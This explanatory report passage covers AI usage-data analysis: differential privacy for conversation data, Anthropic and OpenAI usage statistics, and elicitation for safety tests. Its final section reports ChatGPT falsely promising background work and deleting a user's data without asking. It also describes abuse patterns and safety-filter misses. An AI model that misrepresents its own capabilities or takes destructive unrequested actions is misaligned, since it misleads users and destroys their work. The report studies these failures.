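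That is far stricter than the settings in the original tests. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, because a conversation that was unlikely to be in the sample can't have much influence. If an analysis with ε = 1 uses a random 1% of conversations, its ε for the full set falls to about 0.017. Large groups also help, since the same amount of noise matters less in a group of thousands. But the researchers could not check the labels against the conversations, and treat the results as indications rather than precise measurements.

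### How SHIP changes what the provider releases

Chen, Ni and colleagues at Google and the University of Virginia presented *SHIP* in October 2026. *SHIP* releases an artificial table instead of descriptions. It starts with the questions analysts want to answer, and a model identifies the attributes those questions require, such as the task, the topic and the format of the answer.

For each attribute, SHIP builds a tree of categories. It takes a category from the conversations if enough of them share it after the system adds noise to the count, and a model fills the gaps from general knowledge. SHIP then places every conversation in each tree, which produces a private table with one row per conversation. It takes noisy counts of combinations in this table, such as coding requests that asked for a short answer, and generates artificial rows with roughly the same counts. Analysts can query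 the artificial table any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee, because they are no longer using the real data.

Chen and colleagues had a model answer factual questions about WildChat using only what each system had released. At ε = 1, it got 63% right with SHIP and 6% with Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, which the researchers designed for questions known in advance, whereas Urania is meant for exploring data. The reference answers also used three-level categories like SHIP's. SHIP's score fell to 53% at ε = 5, where weaker privacy should have made the questions easier. Differences of around ten points may therefore not mean much, but the 57-point gap between SHIP and Urania is too large to dismiss for that reason.

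SHIP did poorly on questions about order, and it failed to recover the longer sequences when conversations moved through several topics. Chen and colleagues also leave open how well SHIP would reveal a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, such as Tarnfield's misread tables.

### When the secret is one company's pattern

Urania, SHIP and Google's study of image requests all protect each conversation separately. That may be enough for someone who asks a single medical question, but not for a company that needs to keep secret what it does across all its requests.

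Tarnfield sends 120,000 requests a day, or a million in just over eight days, and about 300,000 of that million concern commercial leases. A provider could publish its total number of lease requests with ε = 1, and the noise would rarely change the figure by more than 5. The guarantee would hold because removing any one request would make almost no difference, but removing all of Tarnfield's would lower the total by about 300,000. If Tarnfield accounted for most of the legal traffic, a competitor could use the published totals to track its expansion into leases.

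When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one conversation weakens to kε for k conversations. Even with the ε of 0.04 in Google's image study, 100 conversations from one customer would have a combined ε of 4, which allows a factor of 55. A million would have a combined ε of 40,000, which gives no protection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users often have several conversations, but leave protection for whole users to future work.

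*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) deals with the problem by capping what each user can contribute. Each record adds at most one unit, divided among a fixed list of topics. If a user's total exceeds the cap, the system scales it down proportionally. It then adds enough noise to the topic totals to hide the entire contribution of a user at the cap. With a cap of 10, Tarnfield's million requests would count as 3 units for leases and 7 for everything else. At ε = 1, the noise on each topic could average about 10 units, so the totals would hardly show whether Tarnfield was a customer.

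The cap removes most information about volume. The provider could still see that leases mattered to many customers, but not that lease requests had grown 18-fold at one of them. As with a minimum group size, the protection depends on who counts as one user. If the cap applied to each of 2,000 lawyers, together they could contribute 20,000 units, and Tarnfield's pattern would reappear. Razeghi tested the user-level method on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on AI traffic.

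Anthropic counts harm to companies as a privacy risk, and its list of outcomes to prevent includes linking a recognisable company to unannounced product plans. But the pilot excluded customers like Tarnfield, so the Imperial College testers couldn't check how well Clio protects those customers.

Differential privacy also protects only the results that leave the analysis. Razeghi's method assumes that whoever holds the original data is trustworthy. Adding noise to the published totals would not hide information about Tarnfield from its own provider, which already has the original data.

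## Which tasks customers bring, and what the figures miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have each studied a million or more conversations this way, and their published results look different. About a third of the conversations in Anthropic's chat app concern computing, mostly coding. In ChatGPT, about one message in 25 is about programming, and nearly three quarters of messages are unrelated to work.

### What people do in the chat apps

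The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that match samples of Claude traffic to O\*NET's lists of occupational tasks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covers 1 million conversations from one week in August 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 36% of them. Teaching and study accounted for 12%, up from 9% at the start of the year.

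Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), the January edition, covers a week in November 2025. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations. The most common, fixing errors in software, accounted for 6%. The classifier labelled 46% of conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that the share of the top ten tasks had fallen to 19% by early February 2026. One reason is that newer users were asking about sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance. Another is that coding was moving from the app to Claude Code. Claude Code's traffic goes through the API, so this coding no longer appeared in the app's figures, even if people were doing as much of it as before. Personal use rose to 42%, and coursework fell to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Work stayed at about 46%.

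Each of these samples covered about a week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled continuously and found that use varied by day and hour. The personal share rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The June edition also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth.

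The ChatGPT study covers May 2024 to mid-2025. The non-work share of messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, although the number of work messages grew too. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 80% of use, while programming made up only 4.2%.

### Why the two companies' pictures differ

Some of the difference between the ChatGPT and Claude figures comes from how the categories were defined. OpenAI's classifier separated work from everything else, so most homework presumably counted as non-work. Adding coursework to personal use gives Claude a non-work share of 54% in both November and February, closer to ChatGPT's 73% but still well below it. "Computer and mathematical tasks" is also a broader category than "programming", but not by enough to explain the gap between Claude's 36% and ChatGPT's 4%.

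Anthropic's categories describe tasks, not the people who bring them. Anthropic may count fan fiction written for fun under a professional writer's task. In a survey for the June edition, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions.

The companies also count different things. Suppose 90 people each have five everyday conversations a week, with four messages per conversation. Ten programmers each have 20 conversations a week, with 15 messages per conversation, and each of their messages triggers ten requests to the model as a coding tool reads files and runs tests.

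| Unit counted | Everyday use | Programming | Programming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Conversations | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| Messages | 1,800 | 3,000 | 63% |
| Requests to the model | 1,800 | 30,000 | 94% |

Anthropic counts conversations in its app and single requests in its API, while the ChatGPT figures are shares of messages. Counting messages raises the programming share in this example, so the difference in units probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure is so low. Counting tokens would change the shares again, since in Anthropic's June data a conversation that built an app typically used about 15 times as many tokens as one that produced an explanation.

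People probably bring different tasks to ChatGPT and Claude mainly because the products attract different people. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by mid-2025. Appel and colleagues think coding is prominent on Claude partly because the model is good at it and partly because developers adopt new tools quickly and often don't need anyone's approval to do so.

Differences remain even when the companies study similar users. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of those in Claude's apps and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, and found that reading and writing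 made up over half of the average scientist's use. That average weights every scientist equally, whereas a count of sessions gives someone with 500 sessions 100 times the weight of someone with five. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million Gemini interactions and found that the main uses were general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. A provider that knew only its own figures could easily mistake its customers' habits for those of scientists in general.

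### What API traffic adds

The September 2025 report was the first in the series to include API traffic, using 1 million requests from August 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of these requests, and office and administrative work made up about 10%. The office and administrative share rose to 13% by November. About 5% of the August requests were for building or testing other AI systems, 4.7% were for marketing material, and 1.9% were for processing business and recruitment data.

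The January report compared a million API requests with a million app conversations from the same week:

| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 34% | 46% |
| Share of the ten most common tasks | 24% | 32% |
| Task handed over with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Estimated time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
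| Judged successful by Claude | 67% | 49% |

Anthropic classifies use as "automation" when people hand Claude a whole task, perhaps with some feedback, and as "augmentation" when they learn from it, work through a task with it or have it check their work. In August 2025, 77% of API requests were automation and 12% were augmentation, while use of the app was split about evenly between the two. The difference is unsurprising, since API requests come from software and often nobody is there to reply.

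Small changes in these shares are hard to interpret. On Claude.ai, automation fell from 49% in August to 45% in November, and Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged people to collaborate more. But it had also changed the model that labelled the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with an older model, the share also changed from 49% to 45%. Anthropic expects such effects to be modest, but a modest effect could explain a four-point fall.

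API customers pay by the token, so their traffic also shows how use varies with cost. Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same broad occupation, allowing for how people worked with Claude on them, and found that a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would increase use by only about 3%, and the provider's revenue would fall by about 7%. Without those adjustments, a 1% higher average cost went with about 3% more use, because coding is both costly and popular.

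That estimate is a weak basis for setting prices. It compares different tasks at one moment, so it doesn't measure what happens when a price changes or how many customers would leave for a cheaper rival. Cost explained only 2.5% of the remaining variation in use, and Appel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Other evidence suggests that API customers do consider cost. In February 2026, for each extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, the share of requests that went to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model, was 2.8 percentage points higher in the API and 1.5 points higher in the app.

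Each API record, however, is a single prompt and response, and Anthropic had no data linking it to the requests before and after it. Claude Code divides a job into many small requests, which the classifier may label as different tasks. This is one reason the top ten tasks' share of API traffic rose only from 32% to 33% between November and February, even as coding grew. To study coding agents, Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 whole Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

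### Who is missing from the samples

The August 2025 API sample came from customers who accounted for roughly half of the usage of Anthropic's own API. Appel and colleagues don't say who made up the other half. It probably includes customers with zero data retention, since Anthropic doesn't normally keep their prompts, and those customers may well have the most sensitive work.

Customers who reach Claude through a cloud reseller are missing too, because the reports cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. The app samples come from the Free, Pro and Max plans, so a bank employee who uses Claude through her employer's Enterprise plan would appear in neither the app sample nor the API sample.

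Anthropic also removes conversations that its safety systems have flagged, which makes the figures a poor guide to misuse. Some abuse still gets through and can look like demand. Anthropic left Wyoming out of its comparison of US states in January because abusive traffic made up a large part of the usage there. The ChatGPT study excluded people who had opted out of training, who may ask about different things than other users do.

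If Tarnfield's lawyers draft with Claude but check citations with Gemini, Anthropic's traffic data won't show their demand for citation checking. The data also leaves out people who have given up on a product, so the long-standing users who remain tend to be the ones it suits.

Nearly all the published figures also come from the companies themselves, which choose what to release. Anthropic believes its 2026 pilot was the first time outsiders had run public studies on an AI company's usage data.

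### Tasks that nobody brings

People stop asking for things a model does badly. Suppose Tarnfield's lawyers have 100 typed leases and 100 scanned ones each week, and the model reviews 90% of the typed ones correctly but only 20% of the scans. After a month, the lawyers upload only ten scans a week and read the rest themselves. When the provider later releases a better model, they upload all their scans again.

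| | Typed leases reviewed correctly | Scanned leases reviewed correctly | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, first month | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 55% |
| Old model, after lawyers give up on most scans | 90 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 84% |
| Better model, lawyers return | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 78% |

The success rate rises by 29 points when the lawyers stop trusting the model, and falls by six points when a better model becomes available. Scans also drop from half of the requests to 9%, so an analyst who looked only at volume would conclude that few people needed them.

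Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It estimated from its November data that Claude succeeded half the time on API tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours and on app tasks that would take about 19 hours. The equivalent figure on METR's software benchmark was 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models available at the time. METR sets every model the same tasks, whereas customers choose what to bring and, in the app, can correct Claude along the way. The 19-hour figure also comes from extending a trend line.

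The research on scientists suggests that this kind of selection is widespread. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that they used Claude most where AI already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), tasks in the top fifth for theoretical AI capability got two to four times as much use as the time researchers spend on them would suggest. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which included most physical work, got almost none. That is expected for physical work, since a chat assistant can't run laboratory experiments. But scientists also made little use of Claude for generating ideas, which requires no laboratory and which they rated among the most important parts of research. The usage figures can't show whether they found its ideas poor, preferred to do that part themselves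 or never tried.

Surveys can fill part of this gap. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked users how much of their work AI could do on its own, and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. Their estimates were generally higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had already seen people do with Claude. One likely reason is that nobody does every task listed for their job. The survey left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it provides little information about people who tried Claude and found it useless.

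### How Claude's own judgement enters the figures

Anthropic gets the success rates by prompting Claude to assess whether Claude completed the task. To check the labels for the app, a researcher compared them with their own ratings of a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, Anthropic used internal and artificial examples. It found that a simple question about success matched human ratings better than a detailed one, and describes its measures as "directionally accurate". They are probably accurate enough to show that coding requests succeed less often (61%) than requests for help managing everyday life (78%), but not that the rate for coding is exactly 61%.

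API requests are particularly hard to judge. If Tarnfield's software needs a dozen requests to review a lease, Claude may respond to the first one by asking only for the client's earlier contracts. A model that judged this exchange alone could reasonably label the review as not done. Anthropic suggests that success is higher in the app because people can clarify and correct. That is plausible, but some of the 18-point gap may come from judging fragments of longer jobs.

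These judgements also feed into Anthropic's economic estimates. For each task, it calculates

gain = success rate × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The average app conversation concerned a task that would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. With a success rate of 67%, the gain is 0.67 × ln(12.4), or about 1.7. If the true rate were 57%, the gain would be 15% lower. Including success rates cut Anthropic's estimate of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using app data, and to 1.0 using API data. Claude estimated the times as well, although Anthropic has found that its estimates correlate with the actual time people spend on software tasks.

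Claude also has no information about what happens after a conversation ends. A lawyer may paste a clause from Claude into a contract and lose a dispute over it two years later. In the June survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. Those answers cover what happened after the conversations, but they come from regular users describing their own performance.

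### Which decisions the figures can inform

Usage figures are most useful for deciding what to test. Fixing software errors accounted for one in ten API requests in November 2025, so a provider that tested its models mainly on essays would miss much of what its customers do. Providers should also test tasks the way customers bring them. Claude.ai users who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Providers can also use seasonal patterns to time their tests, for example by finishing tests of tax advice before April.

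The figures can also point to countries and professions that need more attention. In August 2025, legal requests were five times as common in Brazil as worldwide, which is a good reason to test Claude on Brazilian law in Portuguese. Nigeria used Claude only a fifth as much as expected for its working-age population. Lower income may explain part of that gap, since use per person rises by about 0.7% for every 1% increase in GDP per person. A provider would have to test Yoruba and Hausa directly to find out whether Claude works badly in them. Smaller communities may not appear at all, because Anthropic drops any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts.

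Usage figures are much weaker evidence about cause and effect. The share of conversations that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% in 2025, after Anthropic launched web search. The launch is the obvious explanation, but Claude's user base was also changing. To measure the launch's effect, Anthropic would have to give web search to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. It would also have to follow people's work outside the app to find out whether the searches saved anyone time.

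## What skilled users reveal about getting better results

How well a request turns out depends on the user as well as the model. Some customers get good results from a model that others have given up on, and a provider may be able to learn why by studying the successful customers' requests.

Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and settings that draw the best performance out of a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester can write a prompt that splits a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, keep the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute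 would have.

A test score describes a model together with one way of using it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens per task and let them revise and resubmit their answers. Resubmitting raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The larger token budgets helped a lot in mathematics but made little difference in medicine. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on some agent tasks, how the model was used mattered much more than which version it was.

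A provider's testers have to cover many kinds of task. Tarnfield can spend a year on contract review alone, so it could well find that the model can do something the provider's tests missed.

### How experienced Claude users differ from new ones

Anthropic's *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, groups the Claude.ai users in its February sample by experience, separating those who had signed up at least six months earlier from everyone else.

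Anthropic found that experienced users brought more demanding tasks and were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. For each additional year since a user signed up, understanding their prompts required almost one more year of schooling. AI research and manuscript revision were typical of long-standing users, while new users more often asked for haikus or party food ideas. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, experienced users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply give Claude an instruction, and more often worked through a task with it over several rounds.

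Experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than new users', with Claude judging success. To check whether this only reflected their choice of tasks, Anthropic compared experienced and new users within the same narrow category, such as financial analysis of particular companies. The gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the comparison also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

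Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. It also acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. The Decoder mentions these caveats too, but under the heading "AI skill improves with practice", which is more than the study showed.

### Heavy users of agents and business plans

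Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured expertise more directly, using Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required a concrete sign, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

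This gap is much larger than the one in the March study, but Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. The study also defined expertise as knowledge of the subject, which is different from skill with AI. An accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. A provider can't give that knowledge to other users by improving a prompt.

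Experienced users also give agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, so some may have stopped approving each step because they were tired of the prompts.

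The same study suggests that most people use less of a model's ability than they could. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a person's working time and the second is Claude's.

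OpenAI's comparisons of heavy and typical users mostly measure how much each group uses AI. OpenAI found in 2025 that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee, and that people who used AI more and for a wider range of tasks saved more time. However, people whose work suits AI also have more reason to use it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of business customers that generate the most output per user with those in the middle. The top group generated 2.6 times as much per user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. At the top firms, 19% of weekly users used "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions, compared with 3% at typical firms. But agents produce far more text per job than chat assistants, so a firm that switched to agents would move up the ranking even if its results were no better.

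### Why experience may not be the cause

Suppose 1,000 lawyers start using a model, and each has it review one lease a week. Half work with standard leases, which the model reviews correctly 80% of the time. The other half work with leases that have decades of amendments, and the model reviews only 40% of those correctly. Nobody's prompting improves. After six months, 50 of the lawyers with standard leases and 200 of those with amended leases have stopped using the model.

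| | Standard leases reviewed correctly | Amended leases reviewed correctly | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, all 1,000 lawyers | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% |
| Six months later, the 750 who stayed | 360 of 450 | 120 of 300 | 64% |

The lawyers who stayed have a success rate 4 percentage points higher than a new group of the same kind would have, a gap as large as the one Anthropic found after applying all its controls. Comparing people within the same task wouldn't help if the classifier labelled both kinds of document "commercial lease review".

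The overall rate would also rise to 64% if everyone stayed and the lawyers learned to bring three standard leases for every two amended ones. Knowing which leases to bring is a useful skill, but it wouldn't show the provider how to get better results on the amended ones.

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) tracked Anthropic's staff this way and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Fixed differences between employees can't explain the rise, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from practice and how much from the tools.

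### Experiments that separate skill from selection

A provider could test the effect of experience when it launches a product with a waiting list. It would give a random half of the list access six months early, then have both halves work on the same contracts with the same model. Lawyers would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. People who had stopped using the product would also have to take the test, or the comparison would leave out users who quit because they were dissatisfied.

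The provider could test whether a technique can be taught by teaching it to a random half of its new users. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, ran a similar experiment with 164 law students taking an exam. Some had no access to a language model, some had access, and some had access plus about ten minutes of training. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than those who had access without training. But the training also raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, so some of the gain may have come from more students using the model rather than from students using it better.

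Experiments also have to keep track of people who drop out. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) tested several ways of teaching first-year programming students in Canada to write prompts that help them learn. When the researchers tested the students again later, similar shares had dropped out of each group, and those who left had started with about the same prompting ability as those who stayed. Anthropic couldn't make this check in its March study.

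In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The researchers assigned access to the model but not this skill, so the skill may not have caused the improvement. Giving people concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas relate, made the results more even.

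### What a provider can do with a promising technique

Before acting on a technique that seems to work for customers, a provider should run a fixed set of tasks with and without it. If it helps, the provider can change the default settings, write a guide, build the technique into a product or use it in its own tests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic concluded that many people were approving requests without really looking, and in August 2026 it made an automated check the default on several plans. Anthropic could tell from the usage figures that the old default wasn't working as intended, but it needed separate tests to find out whether the new one was safe.

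Guides are cheaper, but providers can easily base them on weak evidence. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) checked 9,830 conversations for 11 good habits, such as questioning Claude's reasoning. Conversations in which people refined Claude's answers showed an average of 2.67 other habits, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users told Claude how to work with them in only 30% of conversations. Anthropic turned these findings into advice for workplace teams in *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't measure whether the habits led to better results. Refining answers also makes a conversation longer, which gives users more chances to show other habits.

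If a provider builds a technique into the product, users don't have to learn it. For example, contract-review software could automatically have the model check its own findings. This would help new users most and shrink the advantage of customers who had worked out the technique themselves.

### Why better techniques matter for safety tests

Providers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before deciding how to release them. If the testers use weak techniques, a model can look safer than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task would take a person if models could complete it 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours,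 until it had at least 30 million tokens.

A determined attacker will keep going after the testers' budget runs out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that says testers should put in as much effort as the likely attackers could, but marks the policy down for not specifying what resources it assumes those attackers have.

Customer traffic can show an AI company's testers which techniques to try. If security companies find many more software flaws by having one copy of a model search and another check its findings, the AI company should use the same setup when it tests the model's hacking ability. Retesting the model is useful even after release, because the company can still tighten its safeguards.

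It isn't clear how much traffic would add to what testers can find on their own. AISI discovered the effect of larger budgets through its own experiments, and none of the Anthropic or OpenAI usage studies described here reports an ability that customers found before the company did. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, already draws out much of their ability on tasks with checkable answers. More may remain hidden on tasks where success is harder to check. If so, customers' techniques would add more to tests of legal advice than to tests of hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

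### Who benefits from Tarnfield's prompt sequence

Suppose Tarnfield has spent a year developing a sequence of four requests for reviewing a lease. In the first, the model lists the defined terms, and in the second, it rewrites each clause with the definitions filled in. In the third, it compares the clauses with Tarnfield's own list of 60 checks. In the fourth, a fresh copy of the model argues that each suspicious clause is normal, and the warning is dropped if the argument holds up. The sequence raises the share of leases reviewed correctly from 70% to 90%.

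The provider could copy the sequence, including the wording and the 60 checks, into its own legal product. It would need Tarnfield's content to do this, and Tarnfield would lose most of what it had paid for.

The provider could also learn only the general technique of having a second copy of the model argue against the first one's findings. It would need only a label such as "uses a second request to challenge the first", and none of Tarnfield's wording. Tarnfield would struggle to claim it invented the technique, because mutual criticism is already on AISI's public list. But Tarnfield paid to find out that it works on leases, and its competitors would get the benefit for free if the provider built it into the model's default behaviour.

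Or the provider might notice only that a better method exists. It could see that Tarnfield sends four requests per lease while its competitors send one, and that Tarnfield's lawyers rarely have to repeat a question. The provider's engineers could then look for their own method, knowing they were likely to find one, and it would be almost impossible for Tarnfield to prove that its traffic had prompted the search.

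However, Anthropic can't reliably link API requests to each other, so it might see each of the four prompts without realising that they belong together. A minimum group size of 20 customers would also keep Tarnfield's sequence out of the results for as long as it was unusual.

But a technique that makes a model much more dangerous may also start with a single customer, and the same rule would hide it from safety testers. The provider could let a small safety team study rare techniques and forbid it from sharing them with product staff. But if the model's scores suddenly jumped, product staff would still know to look for a better technique.

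## Finding failures and abuse in live conversations

A model can make a mistake, a user can misuse it, or a safety filter can misclassify a conversation, and each of these problems leaves different evidence.

If the model overlooks an indemnity clause in a contract that one of Tarnfield's lawyers uploads, the best evidence is often the lawyer's reaction, though the lawyer may complain, ask again or say nothing. If a lawyer asks the model to backdate a document and it does, nobody in the conversation complains, and the evidence is in the request. When a filter blocks a laboratory's lease because it lists toxic chemicals, the provider has a record of the block. There is no such record when a filter lets a harmful request through, so the provider has to check the conversation in some other way to notice the failure.

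### Searching for conversations that turn sour

OpenAI has tried using users' reactions to find ChatGPT's mistakes (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). It used reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, to search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted evidence for each diagnosis, and grouped the problems into themes. The conversations came from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

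In one case, ChatGPT promised a user that it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work in the background. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry and finally asked where the work was. ChatGPT then admitted that it couldn't do it. The judge identified the false promise because ChatGPT's later statements contradicted its earlier ones.

In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells in particular columns or entire rows. ChatGPT didn't ask, and wrote code that deleted whole rows without a backup. The user ran it and reported, surprised and annoyed, that all their data was gone. Without that message, the mistake would have been hard to detect, because the code matched one reading of the request.

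Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Reviewing these conversations helps find new kinds of failure but misses most individual failures. For example, if mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations.

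The search can also accidentally catch misuse. One user had ChatGPT polish increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges flagged the conversation because they mistook the distress in the messages for the user's own.

### How good the judges are

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of all problem conversations that it flags. A judge can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

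F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges and compared their F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-5 scored highest, followed by o3 and o1. The newer models scored higher because they had better recall. The judges also rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and the newer models' ratings were closer to those of human experts. o1 was about a year old at the time, so this kind of search had only recently become practical.

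The test conversations came partly from real traffic and partly from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, and they contained more problems than ordinary traffic does. Precision would therefore be lower in live use, as it is for any rare category. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problem conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 100,000 |
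| With a problem | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 16 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 91% | 4% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Searching only conversations where the user's mood has worsened would double the share that contain a problem, but only to about 7%. Someone would have to check the flagged conversations again before acting on them.

### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

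Users' mood does little to reveal misuse when the model is giving them what they want. Some abuse also can't be detected from any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations, found with Clio, in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but they came from a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network.

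In another group of conversations, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught several attempts at abuse that a search for matching text would have missed.

Anthropic staff review the flagged conversations before banning accounts on the basis of a Clio group. The company also ran Clio on traffic it was particularly unsure about, including the first conversations in which Claude operated a computer and conversations about the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

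For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some of the traffic from its own API, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention. Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is poor at finding a single extreme case. Linking a user's separate conversations could help, but the provider would have to keep more data.

### Where the safety filter goes wrong

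Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety filters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning each one was. They then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the filters had flagged. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

The groups where they disagreed were the useful ones. The filters often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain the kind of personal details people use to track someone. They also flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

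The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited too. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the filters missed.

This method treats Claude's rating as correct. When the two measures disagree, the rating could be wrong, and when both make the same mistake, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

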